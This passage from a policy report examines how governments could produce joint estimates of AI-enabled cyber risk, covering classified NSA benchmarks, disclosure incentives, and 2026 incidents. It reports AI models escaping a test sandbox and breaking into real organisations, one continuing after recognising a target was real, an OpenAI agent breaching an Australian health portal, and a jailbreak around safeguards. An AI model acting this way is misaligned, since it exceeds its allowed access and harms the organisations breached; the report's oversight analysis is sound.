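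| Clearinghouse and working groups (FAS) | Yes, by law | Indirect: agencies learn about it as they respond | Some member agencies | Mixed: an export-control office coordinates | Little: exemptions would protect company reports |
| European commission (Negele and colleagues) | By request | Yes for institutions, little on single operators | Depends on national governments | Strong, with the right author | Probably, as with Draghi's report |

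Every design includes some way to get developers' evidence, but none would collect the data on patching times, recovery tests and limits on AI agents that an estimate needs. In most cases, assigning an extra task would fix this without creating a new institution. CISA could send the results of its network tests to ODNI, or CAISI could pay for visits to a sample of hospitals. If CAISI spent 5% of its $84 million on these visits, at a hypothetical $40,000 each, it could inspect 105 hospitals a year.

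The independence column also shows weaknesses. In the United States, the Commerce Department has a duty to help business, and the intelligence agencies have an interest in the country leading in AI. IFP supports a bill that could add another conflict, by creating a foundation through which companies and charities could fund work at CAISI and the rest of its parent institute. Donations for a training programme may be harmless, but developers shouldn't pay for tests of their own models.

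### Secrets or openness?

The main dispute, which extends well beyond think tanks, is whether an intelligence agency or a civilian one should lead. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that American intelligence agencies have sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models. OpenAI has lobbied to preserve CAISI's power.

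The best argument for having an intelligence agency lead the estimate is that it is more likely to know what attackers intend. A model that can break into water utilities is much more dangerous if a hostile state has already mapped the utilities' control systems, and only intelligence agencies are likely to know whether one has. They also have secure computers, cleared staff and long practice at getting rival agencies to sign one text. They can get access to models too. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reports that the NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme.

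Supporters of a civilian lead can reply that civilians can handle secrets too. According to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Developers often gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements allowed testing in classified settings alongside experts from other agencies. This shows that CAISI could do secret technical work, but not that it routinely saw intelligence about attackers. Khan suspects that passing on such intelligence may be harder than gathering it. ODNI would also face that difficulty when it tried to warn a rural hospital.

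The main argument for a civilian lead is that hospital managers can't act on an estimate they aren't allowed to read, and outside scientists can't correct it. The government already works openly in other fields. Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* points out that the road-safety agency crashes cars into walls, analyses the damage and shares the data with the public. The NSA's deputy director, by contrast, didn't say which companies were taking part in the testing programme. Operators might also be more willing to admit a failed backup to a health department than to a spy agency.

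But civilian status has not protected openness so far. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. CAISI was still part of the Commerce Department at the time. The intelligence agencies, by contrast, had published their annual threat assessment three months earlier. A legal duty to publish by a fixed date would probably do more for openness than the choice of agency.

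With such a duty in place, a civilian agency seems the better choice to lead a joint estimate. Most evidence of readiness comes from domestic organisations and isn't secret, and some failures, such as an AI agent deleting a clinic's appointments, involve no foreign adversary. A government concerned mainly with attacks by hostile states would have good reason to choose ODNI instead. Whichever agency led would still need evidence from the other.

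Britain has partly avoided the choice through its appointments. Transformer reports that UK AISI, a civilian body, has had an interim director who was previously the chief AI officer at GCHQ, and that its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Such people know whom to ask for secret material and can get ministers to read a finding. However, an adviser to the prime minister may find it awkward to publish a result that embarrasses the government.

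### Two signatures

A government could also use a *two-key* design, giving each half of the estimate to a different body and requiring both to sign the whole. None of the proposals in the table takes this form, so it is an inference from what they leave out. In the United States, CAISI could assess capability and CISA could assess readiness, with help from the NSA and the agencies responsible for each sector. In Britain, UK AISI and the NCSC could sign one judgement instead of publishing companion posts.

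The two agencies would need to produce estimates that can be combined, so they could start by agreeing on a few standard levels of defence. CAISI would estimate how often a model succeeds against each level, and CISA would estimate how many operators are at each level. In the earlier invented example, combining these estimates for the new model and the three groups of operators gives a success rate of about 21% if attackers choose operators at random.

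If attacks then succeeded more often than estimated, the agencies could look for the cause in each half of the estimate. If 45% of operators turned out to be weak rather than 30%, and 45% middling rather than 60%, the success rate would be about 25%, and CISA would have to improve its survey. If the survey was right but the model beat weak operators 60% of the time rather than 40%, the success rate would be about 27%, and CAISI would have to improve its tests.

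Requiring both agencies to sign would also make the text harder to alter quietly, because an official who wanted a softer finding would have to persuade both. The protection would be modest in the United States, where both agencies answer to the president. But either agency could block the estimate by refusing to sign. A deadline would limit that power. If the agencies hadn't agreed by then, each would send its half to ministers or Congress and explain the disagreement.

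The design has other weaknesses. Attackers may switch from well-defended operators to weak ones. Neither half of the estimate would cover this shift, so the agencies would need a small joint team to work out its effect. CISA's signature would also add little to the estimate until the agency had data on operators, and it currently lacks the money and staff to get that data.

### Bills before Congress

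Several bills would improve the American evidence. IFP summarises three of them:

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would extend reporting to models that companies use only internally, including any that show, without prompting, that they can substantially speed up AI research.
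- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report security flaws, illegal conduct or dangers to the public involving AI.

These provisions would mostly strengthen the capability half of the estimate. Incident reports would also help agencies check their forecasts, and whistleblowers could reveal results that a company left out. But none of the provisions that IFP describes would require operators to report how ready they are, or require agencies to combine that information with evidence from developers.

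Lawmakers have introduced bills to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, but none had passed by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Without that basis, a president can rename the centre, cut its budget request or give its work to another agency.

A bill of this kind could include a short clause requiring a joint estimate. The clause would name the agencies that must sign, set a yearly deadline and require a version that operators can read. It should also explicitly require the estimate to state the likelihood and severity of each harm, to avoid repeating the main gap in the 2024 sector assessments.

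## Using classified evidence

Some of the evidence a joint estimate needs will be secret. Intelligence agencies, for example, may know whom attackers intend to target. In the earlier invented example, the new model caused 42.6 outages a year if criminals spread their attacks evenly across operators and 80 if they targeted weak ones. Testing the model could not show which figure is closer, but an intercepted list of targets could.

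Weapons laboratories can judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct, which a developer's staff mostly can't do because the information needed to check it is secret. Agencies can also test models on real government networks with security staff on duty, whereas Zero Energy was a simulation with no security team.

However, secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. UK AISI told readers about the faulty router in Zero Energy, so outsiders could allow for it. If the NSA made the same mistake in a classified test, only people with clearance could find out, and many of them would work for the agency or its contractors. A developer that never learns why the NSA flagged its model can't fix the problem or point out a flaw in the test. The Congressional Research Service adds that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract hackers.

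Operators may lose the most when evidence is classified. A clinic with one part-time technician is unlikely to employ anyone cleared to read a secret warning. At a large utility, a cleared manager still couldn't tell an uncleared technician why one program needed a patch that night. Even CISA, the agency that advises operators, can lack access. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre could use Claude Mythos Preview, but CISA could not.

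### The NSA's classified benchmark

The clearest American case is the classified test of models' hacking ability that Executive Order 14409 created. The table combines the order's text, from the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), with what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported from sources on 4 August about the accompanying voluntary framework.

| Matter | What is public |
|---|---|
| Subject of the test | "Advanced cyber capabilities"; the tasks and scoring are secret |
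| Threshold | No figure; reportedly a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
| Who designates a model | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials |
| Who may see the assessments | AI developers and researchers, "as appropriate" |
| Reports to Congress | None required |
| Appeal by a developer | None provided |
| Open models | Outside the framework |

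The order doesn't say who decides when sharing is appropriate. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd takes this to be the NSA's director. The order calls only the benchmarking process classified, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) describes the threshold as classified too.

The White House has withheld the framework even though it is unclassified. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Companies at the August briefing could not scan or photograph the document, so they are largely relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. One source said the definition of a covered model amounts to the government telling companies that they know when they are making one.

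An outside estimator can infer little from such a system. If the NSA hasn't publicly designated a model, the model may have scored below the threshold, the NSA may never have tested it, or the designation may be secret. If the number of covered models rose from two to six, the models might have improved or the NSA might have lowered its threshold. Even a complete list of covered models would omit open models.

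Members of the two congressional intelligence committees can ask for secret briefings, because American law requires intelligence agencies to keep those committees informed of their activities. But the committees that oversee hospitals and water utilities have no such standing right. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give GAO a role.

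### Should the threshold be secret?

Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts the main argument for secrecy, which is that a public benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can and can't detect. Semafor's commentary adds that early knowledge of a model's abilities could be valuable for American offensive operations as well as defence. Developers could also train their models on published test questions, which would make the scores meaningless.

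These are good reasons to hide the questions and methods, but weaker reasons to hide the threshold. A company could keep its model just below a published threshold only if it could predict the model's score on tasks the company had never seen.

Keeping the threshold secret also creates problems. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objects that a developer can refuse to hand over its model but can't refuse or contest the designation. Nolan (2026) reports critics' fears that the federal government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that by September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit amid allegations that the framework could hide corruption. These allegations aren't evidence of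 corruption, but the government can't easily rebut them without publishing the rules.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a compromise based on export controls. For decades the government published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping its assessment methods secret. A company could check the length of its encryption key against the published threshold and know whether the rules applied.

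The comparison is imperfect because nobody can look up a model's hacking ability in the same way. The nearest substitute is the amount of computing used to train the model. De Mooy warns that developers can stay under a computing limit, that the limit becomes less useful as methods become more efficient, and that further training can make a model more dangerous without pushing it over the limit. She would therefore use the limit only to decide which models to test.

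It seems workable for the NSA to state its threshold publicly in words and keep the test networks secret. For example, it could announce that it designates any model that takes over a defended network without human help in more than half of its attempts. OpenAI already publishes its definition of "Critical" cyber capability. People could argue about what counts as "defended" in the NSA's wording, but developers could prepare, and Congress would notice if the NSA changed the threshold.

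### Senator Warner's account of Claude Mythos

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Warner is vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee and could well have had such a conversation, but nobody from the NSA was at the hearing to confirm or correct him. The Banking Committee's official notice, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, from a trade association, two think tanks and the research institute AI Now.

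*The Economist* quoted the claim, and social media users turned it into "NSA confirms a breach", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, then said that reading the quotation literally would be a mistake and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions.

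On 23 June an unnamed American official gave a narrower account to the Associated Press. Finley (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together. The model identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

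| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Warner said it | Several news organisations report the same words |
| Rudd told him | Warner's word only; the NSA declined to comment |
| Agencies tested Mythos on sensitive government systems | Warner and one unnamed official agree |
| Mythos found weaknesses within hours | The unnamed official's account |
| Mythos broke into almost all classified systems | Unconfirmed; the official's account is narrower |
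| Outsiders used Mythos to hack the NSA | No evidence; the accounts describe an authorised test |

Reuters could not immediately verify the official's account either, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports*.

The speakers' aims also matter. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing before release, and FedScoop reports that he had pressed the Treasury secretary the week before about the dangers of a purely voluntary system. He therefore had a reason to choose the most striking wording, though this doesn't suggest he invented the story. The official may equally have wanted to calm people.

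An estimator can put rough numbers on this. As an invented example, suppose the estimator starts with a 30% chance that Mythos broke into most of the systems it faced. If it did, there is a 90% chance that Warner would describe the test as he did. If it only found weaknesses, the chance is still 50%, because "found a way in" easily becomes "broke in" when people retell it. Warner's statement then raises the estimate from 30% to about 44%.

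Suppose an official would give the narrower account 30% of the time if Mythos had broken in, and 80% of the time if it hadn't. The estimate then falls to about 22%. Together, the two dramatic news stories have moved it by eight points, and even that assumes the two men spoke independently, though both may have relied on the same briefing.

Unclassified evidence helps a little. UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview did not settle whether it could attack well-defended networks. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were asking the government to lift restrictions on the model, so they had an interest too.

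A careful public entry might read: "Claude Mythos probably found weaknesses in sensitive government systems within hours during an authorised test. Our confidence is low because the details come from one unnamed official." An estimator with clearance should ask the NSA which version it tested, how many systems the test included, what access the model started with, how much people helped it, and what counted as breaking in. The answers could move the 22% close to zero or close to 100%.

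### The Iraq estimate of 2002

Officials with full clearance can also misjudge secret evidence. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies finished a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons after about three weeks' work. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that most of the estimate's key judgements overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it.

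One serious error concerned mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The Silberman-Robb commission, a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, found that nearly all the information about them came from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. Germany's intelligence service handled him and passed on reports of what he said, so American analysts could not question him themselves. Some American intelligence officers doubted him, but the estimate did not reflect their doubts.

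AI evidence could fail in a similar way. If one secret test appears in briefings from the NSA, CISA and the Treasury, a minister may count it as three sources. The agencies should therefore record which test each claim relies on.

The document also placed some dissent where readers could easily miss it. The State Department's intelligence bureau's broader disagreement about Iraq's nuclear programme appeared near the front. But its comment that reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious" appeared in an annex about aluminium tubes, far from the main passage on uranium. The *Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary.

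The public saw a different text, a white paper published that same October. In the classified estimate, the agencies admitted that they had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile before they guessed its size. The white paper also gave a guess but left out this admission. It omitted phrases such as "we judge", so opinions read as facts, and it did not name the agencies that disagreed. The Senate committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public. In Britain, the Butler review of 2004 found that the government's public dossier on Iraq had not made the limits of the intelligence clear enough.

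The Silberman-Robb commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. Honest analysts can therefore make the same mistakes, so a joint estimate needs safeguards beyond their integrity.

### Publishing what the secret evidence supports

The agencies can first write the public version from open evidence, with its probabilities, reasons and dissents, and then add a secret annex. This forces them to find out how much the secret evidence changes their judgements. Drafting the public version first won't be enough by itself. Officials had started the Iraq white paper months before the estimate, and the caveats disappeared when they merged the estimate's conclusions into it. Each judgement should therefore have the same probability, confidence and dissent in both versions.

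Suppose the agencies estimate a 35% chance of a serious attack on water utilities from open evidence alone, and 60% when they include classified evidence. They could publish both numbers, so that readers know 25 points depend on evidence they can't check. If the size of the increase might expose a source, the agencies could publish only the 60% and state that it relies partly on classified evidence.

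They then need to declassify what operators can use. Intelligence agencies often write a *tearline*, a passage that gives the finding without the source so that recipients without full clearance may read it. A utility that reads "Criminals are looking for water utilities whose control systems are reachable from the internet" learns what to fix but not who overheard the criminals.

On 2 December 2026, for example, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement on discoveries by AI companies that affect cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the three had assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded there was no immediate and widespread threat. They did not name the affected systems, which is reasonable because naming them before anyone could upgrade would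 help attackers.

But the statement had no timetable. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA's separate advisory called the discoveries and advances in quantum computing a "significant threat". The two descriptions are compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate. But a bank deciding whether to upgrade this year or in three years would still need a probability and a date, and the agencies could probably have given both without naming any system. The statement does at least show that the NSA and CISA can sign the same public judgement about AI.

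The government could also publish yearly statistics. De Mooy asks for the number of models reviewed and the length and outcome of each review, along with prompt notice and a reason whenever a review leads to restrictions. Agencies that failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress.

People from outside the agencies need to check the classified part of a joint estimate. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as assessors already have secure buildings and technical staff with security clearances. Reviewers who had no part in the draft could compare every public sentence with the evidence behind it. Their names and verdict should be public, even if their reasons can't be. Since the research centres hold Pentagon contracts, some reviewers should come from universities or bodies that Congress pays.

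The agencies should report lower confidence when nobody outside can check the evidence. One possible rule is to cap confidence in a judgement that rests on a single secret test at low until a second team repeats the test, and at moderate until outside reviewers have examined it. This would sometimes understate good evidence, which is a real drawback in an emergency, but the agencies could still report a high probability and urge operators to act at once.

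### From nuclear secrets to a filter

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons, shows how people without clearance can use classified knowledge. Anthropic wanted to stop Claude from helping anyone build a nuclear weapon. But weapon design details are classified by law, so Anthropic's staff could not easily tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one.

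According to the company's August 2025 account, the NNSA tested Claude in a secure setting for about a year, then wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The list was controlled but not classified, so Anthropic's engineers could read it. They used it to build a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations automatically. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts instead of real conversations.

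The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. That is a good result, but the test was too small to rule out false alarms. If 150 of the prompts were harmless, the result would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2%, or 2,000 in every 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. In real use, Anthropic found that the classifier flagged some innocent conversations about events in the Middle East, which a second check using the wider context cleared. The classifier also missed about one dangerous prompt in twenty, and a determined user can rephrase a question to try to avoid detection.

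The 94.8% measures how well the classifier applies the NNSA's list. Outsiders can't check whether that list is complete, so the estimate of nuclear risk still depends on trusting the people who wrote the list. Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now made the related criticism in *Wired* that if Claude never learned nuclear secrets, its failure to reveal any doesn't show that the NNSA's testing was thorough.

The same method could help collect evidence of readiness. Suppose the NSA secretly knows that a new model can reliably break into three remote-access programs. The NSA could give CISA a list of 20 programs, with the three hidden among them, and CISA could ask hospitals which ones they use and how quickly they patch them. The hospitals wouldn't need to know which three mattered, and analysts with clearance could use the answers to estimate how many hospitals were exposed.

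## Relying on companies that cooperate by choice

A survey like this works only if the hospitals choose to answer it. Most of the other organisations that hold evidence for a joint estimate can also decline to share it. Developers voluntarily give American agencies early access under Executive Order 14409, and UK AISI tests models under voluntary agreements. During 2026, this cooperation stopped for several weeks in one case, came months late in another, and was hindered by an order from the developer's own government in a third.

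### Why companies share and why they hold back

Developers get expert help in return for access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers had "materially improved the security" of its systems. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the testers had worked with models at several stages of development, early versions of safeguards and internal security information. Developers can fix the weaknesses that government testers report to them before launch.

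Reputation is another motive, because a company that reports its own incident can give the first account of it. When Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations, it listed four differences from a similar incident at OpenAI, all of which made Anthropic look better. Companies may also hope that sharing enough information will persuade legislators not to pass a law.

Operators share information mainly to get warnings and help in return. A water utility that reports a strange login, for example, may learn that four other utilities have seen the same one.

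Companies may hold back for fear of liability, since a frank report can become evidence in court. O'Brien and colleagues warn that vague reporting rules can lead some companies to report too much, to avoid punishment for staying silent, and others too little, for fear that the law won't protect what they report. Test results can also help rivals, and a leaked description of a jailbreak can help criminals. Investors may sell if a developer admits that its safeguards failed, and depositors may leave a bank that admits it can't restore its payment system.

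However, developers don't always want their models to look harmless. A high score for finding software flaws is good advertising to security companies, so a developer may publish results that show an alarming capability and withhold those that show a weak safeguard.

### What an estimator can infer from silence

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published a simple economic model of this problem in 1981, and Ronald Dye extended it in 1985. To apply it here, suppose an AI model's danger is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The developer learns the number from a test and wants the estimator to believe it is low. The developer can withhold the result but can't forge it.

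Suppose everyone knows that each developer ran the test. If all developers stayed silent, the estimator would assume an average danger of 0.5, so any developer with a lower result would gain by publishing it. Only developers with results above 0.5 would then stay silent, and their average is 0.75. Those with results below 0.75 would now gain by publishing too, which would raise the average for the rest to 0.875. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible result has nothing to gain from publishing, so the estimator can infer that result from silence.

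In Dye's version, the developer may not have run the test, and the estimator can't tell. Let *p* be the chance that it did, and *t* the level above which it hides the result. A developer with a result of exactly *t* gains nothing either way, so *t* must equal the average danger that the estimator infers from silence:

t = [(1 − p) × ½ + p(1 − t) × (1 + t)/2] / [(1 − p) + p(1 − t)]

The first term in the numerator covers developers that never tested, whose average danger is ½. The second covers developers that are hiding a result, whose average danger is halfway between *t* and 1. The denominator is the total probability that a developer stays silent. Solving for *t* gives *t* = 1 / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

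| Chance that the developer tested | Hides results above | Chance that a developer hides a result | Share of silent developers that are hiding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | 21% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.76 | 22% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.91 | 9% | 90% |

When the chance that a developer has run the test is 50%, a developer with a result of 0.95 stays silent, and the estimator puts the danger at 0.59. Raising the chance of testing to 90% hardly changes the chance of a hidden result, because developers become more willing to publish but more of them have a bad result to hide. The chance of a hidden result falls substantially only when the estimator is nearly certain that the test took place.

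Companies should have to declare which tests they ran, even if the results stay confidential. They should also declare any searches of old logs for incidents. Both Anthropic and OpenAI found their 2026 break-ins through such searches, which outsiders would not normally know had happened.

A declaration rule could also discourage testing. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) that a seller forced to reveal its test results may prefer not to test. The agencies would therefore need a short list of compulsory tests. Real developers can also influence a result without forging it, for instance by giving an AI too few tokens, which the theoretical model leaves out. The mechanism also fails if ministers treat a developer's silence as good news.

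The same reasoning applies to operators. In the earlier example of 100 hospitals, 15 of the 75 that replied failed the standard for tested recovery. If the other 25 failed at the same rate, 20% of all the hospitals would be unready. The model gives a reason to expect more than 20%, though probably less than the maximum of 40%, because some of the 25 were just too busy to reply.

### Anthropic's pause in outside testing

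On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models had reached the internet from the test environment of Irregular, a security company, and broken into the systems of three real organisations.

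Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of real data and continued after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An unreleased model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

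Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the search began. By 31 August it had resumed tests by outside groups, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so the pause lasted up to 39 days. UK AISI estimates that the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate it grows by about a fifth in 39 days, so the pause alone would not have made an estimate badly out of date. The timing of the pause was more awkward, because Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and outside testers may have had little time to test that model's hacking ability before release.

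Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the test set-up was more at fault than the models' behaviour. By the end of August it also blamed the models, saying that they may have explained away evidence that the targets were real, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. An estimator who relied on the July account would have learned little about the risk of malfunction.

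Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept conditions, and as worded this includes government testers. By default the test environment must have no internet access. Testers should first have the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that each task can be solved, and monitor the runs as they happen. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the testers to determine whether they can reliably stop a model that exceeds its limits.

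These precautions are sensible, and pausing was reasonable while the test environments were unsafe. But they also mean that the company being examined helps set the terms.

The incidents also produced some evidence about readiness. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed. Two cases can't show how common such failures are, but they are still useful because estimators rarely get results from live systems whose staff weren't expecting a test.

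### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurer Medicare. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

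| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days | Neither OpenAI nor the agency noticed until OpenAI reviewed billions of old runs |
| Internal record to first notice | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew and did not tell the Australian government |
| First notice to the prime minister's office | 9 days | The agency checked the report, took the portal offline and briefed its minister |

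OpenAI sent the notice at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the company's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to learn more of the facts first. He conceded that this was a mistake and that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. The company says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

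Kwon's explanation is plausible, since an early report can be wrong and cause needless alarm. But the agency needed only a few facts to start looking for a flaw, and OpenAI could have corrected the details later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates.

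The recipients had reasons to keep quiet too. The agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without "mutual agreement". That is understandable while staff are repairing a system, but estimators can't rely on the victim to tell them about a breach. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about this one only on the ninth day, after a ministerial adviser asked whether anyone had told it. Copying the first notice to the institute and the national cyber agency would have avoided that delay.

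### Access cut off by a government

A developer willing to share may still be unable to. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone because, according to the University of Surrey, it could not separate foreign from American users at short notice.

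The US government's order to suspend access gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials believed they knew of a way to bypass the safeguards. The company complied but objected that one narrow jailbreak should not force the recall of a commercial model. The government lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later.

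Allied testers probably lost little evidence about these two models. UK AISI had tested Fable 5 before launch, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*. If its staff lost access, they missed up to three weeks of further work, including a chance to check the alleged way around the safeguards. Any loss was temporary, because UK AISI was reporting on its tests of Mythos 5 by 4 August. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order also covered cyber defenders in partner countries. If they had been using the models to find and fix flaws, the order reduced their readiness.

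A more important gap came in September, when Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before release, according to a Financial Times report cited in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", but that statement doesn't give a reason for the restriction.

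A possible explanation came later that month, when Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold their newest models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". But only weeks earlier, UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or it allowed exceptions.

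Testing a model after release only partly substitutes for testing it before, because the developer has less opportunity to change the safeguards. According to eWeek, Mythos 5.1 shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, which more people can use. British testers could have studied Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, but that would not have shown what an attacker could do after getting past them.

In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the announcement did not name every model. Narayan also said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

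The University of Surrey recommends that governments guarantee each other access to models instead of relying on commercial contracts. That would help with ordinary disputes, though Washington could presumably still suspend access in an emergency. An allied government should therefore also keep testing open-weight models, because a foreign order can't cut off its access to a model it has already copied. For all other models, the government should record the last version it tested and state lower confidence in its estimate as that version ages.

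### Legal protection for operators

Three main federal laws offer uneven protection to American operators that share information, and the oldest of them fits readiness data best.

| Law | What it covers | Limits for a joint estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 | Security information that operators volunteer, including vulnerability tests and recovery plans | Operators must submit it through the proper channel, and regulators can still act on what they learn elsewhere |
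| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Technical signs of attack, and defensive measures | Temporary, and a poor fit for facts such as the date of the last recovery test |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 | Compulsory reports within 72 hours of a serious incident, or 24 hours of a ransom payment | Depends on a final rule from CISA, and covers incidents rather than readiness |

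The 2015 law protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information in the permitted way. Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025, revived it in November, and later extended it only to 30 September 2026. A utility's lawyers therefore have to check that the law is still in force before engineers rely on it. Even if it is, a law that Congress renews for a few months at a time is a weak basis for a yearly survey.

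CISA planned to finish the rule under the 2022 law in October 2025 and then postponed it to May 2026, but the definition that Khan found unsettled was still missing after that date. Once the rule applies, the law will exempt the reports from freedom-of-information requests and limit their use in court. But an operator with weak defences will have nothing to report if it has never suffered a serious attack.

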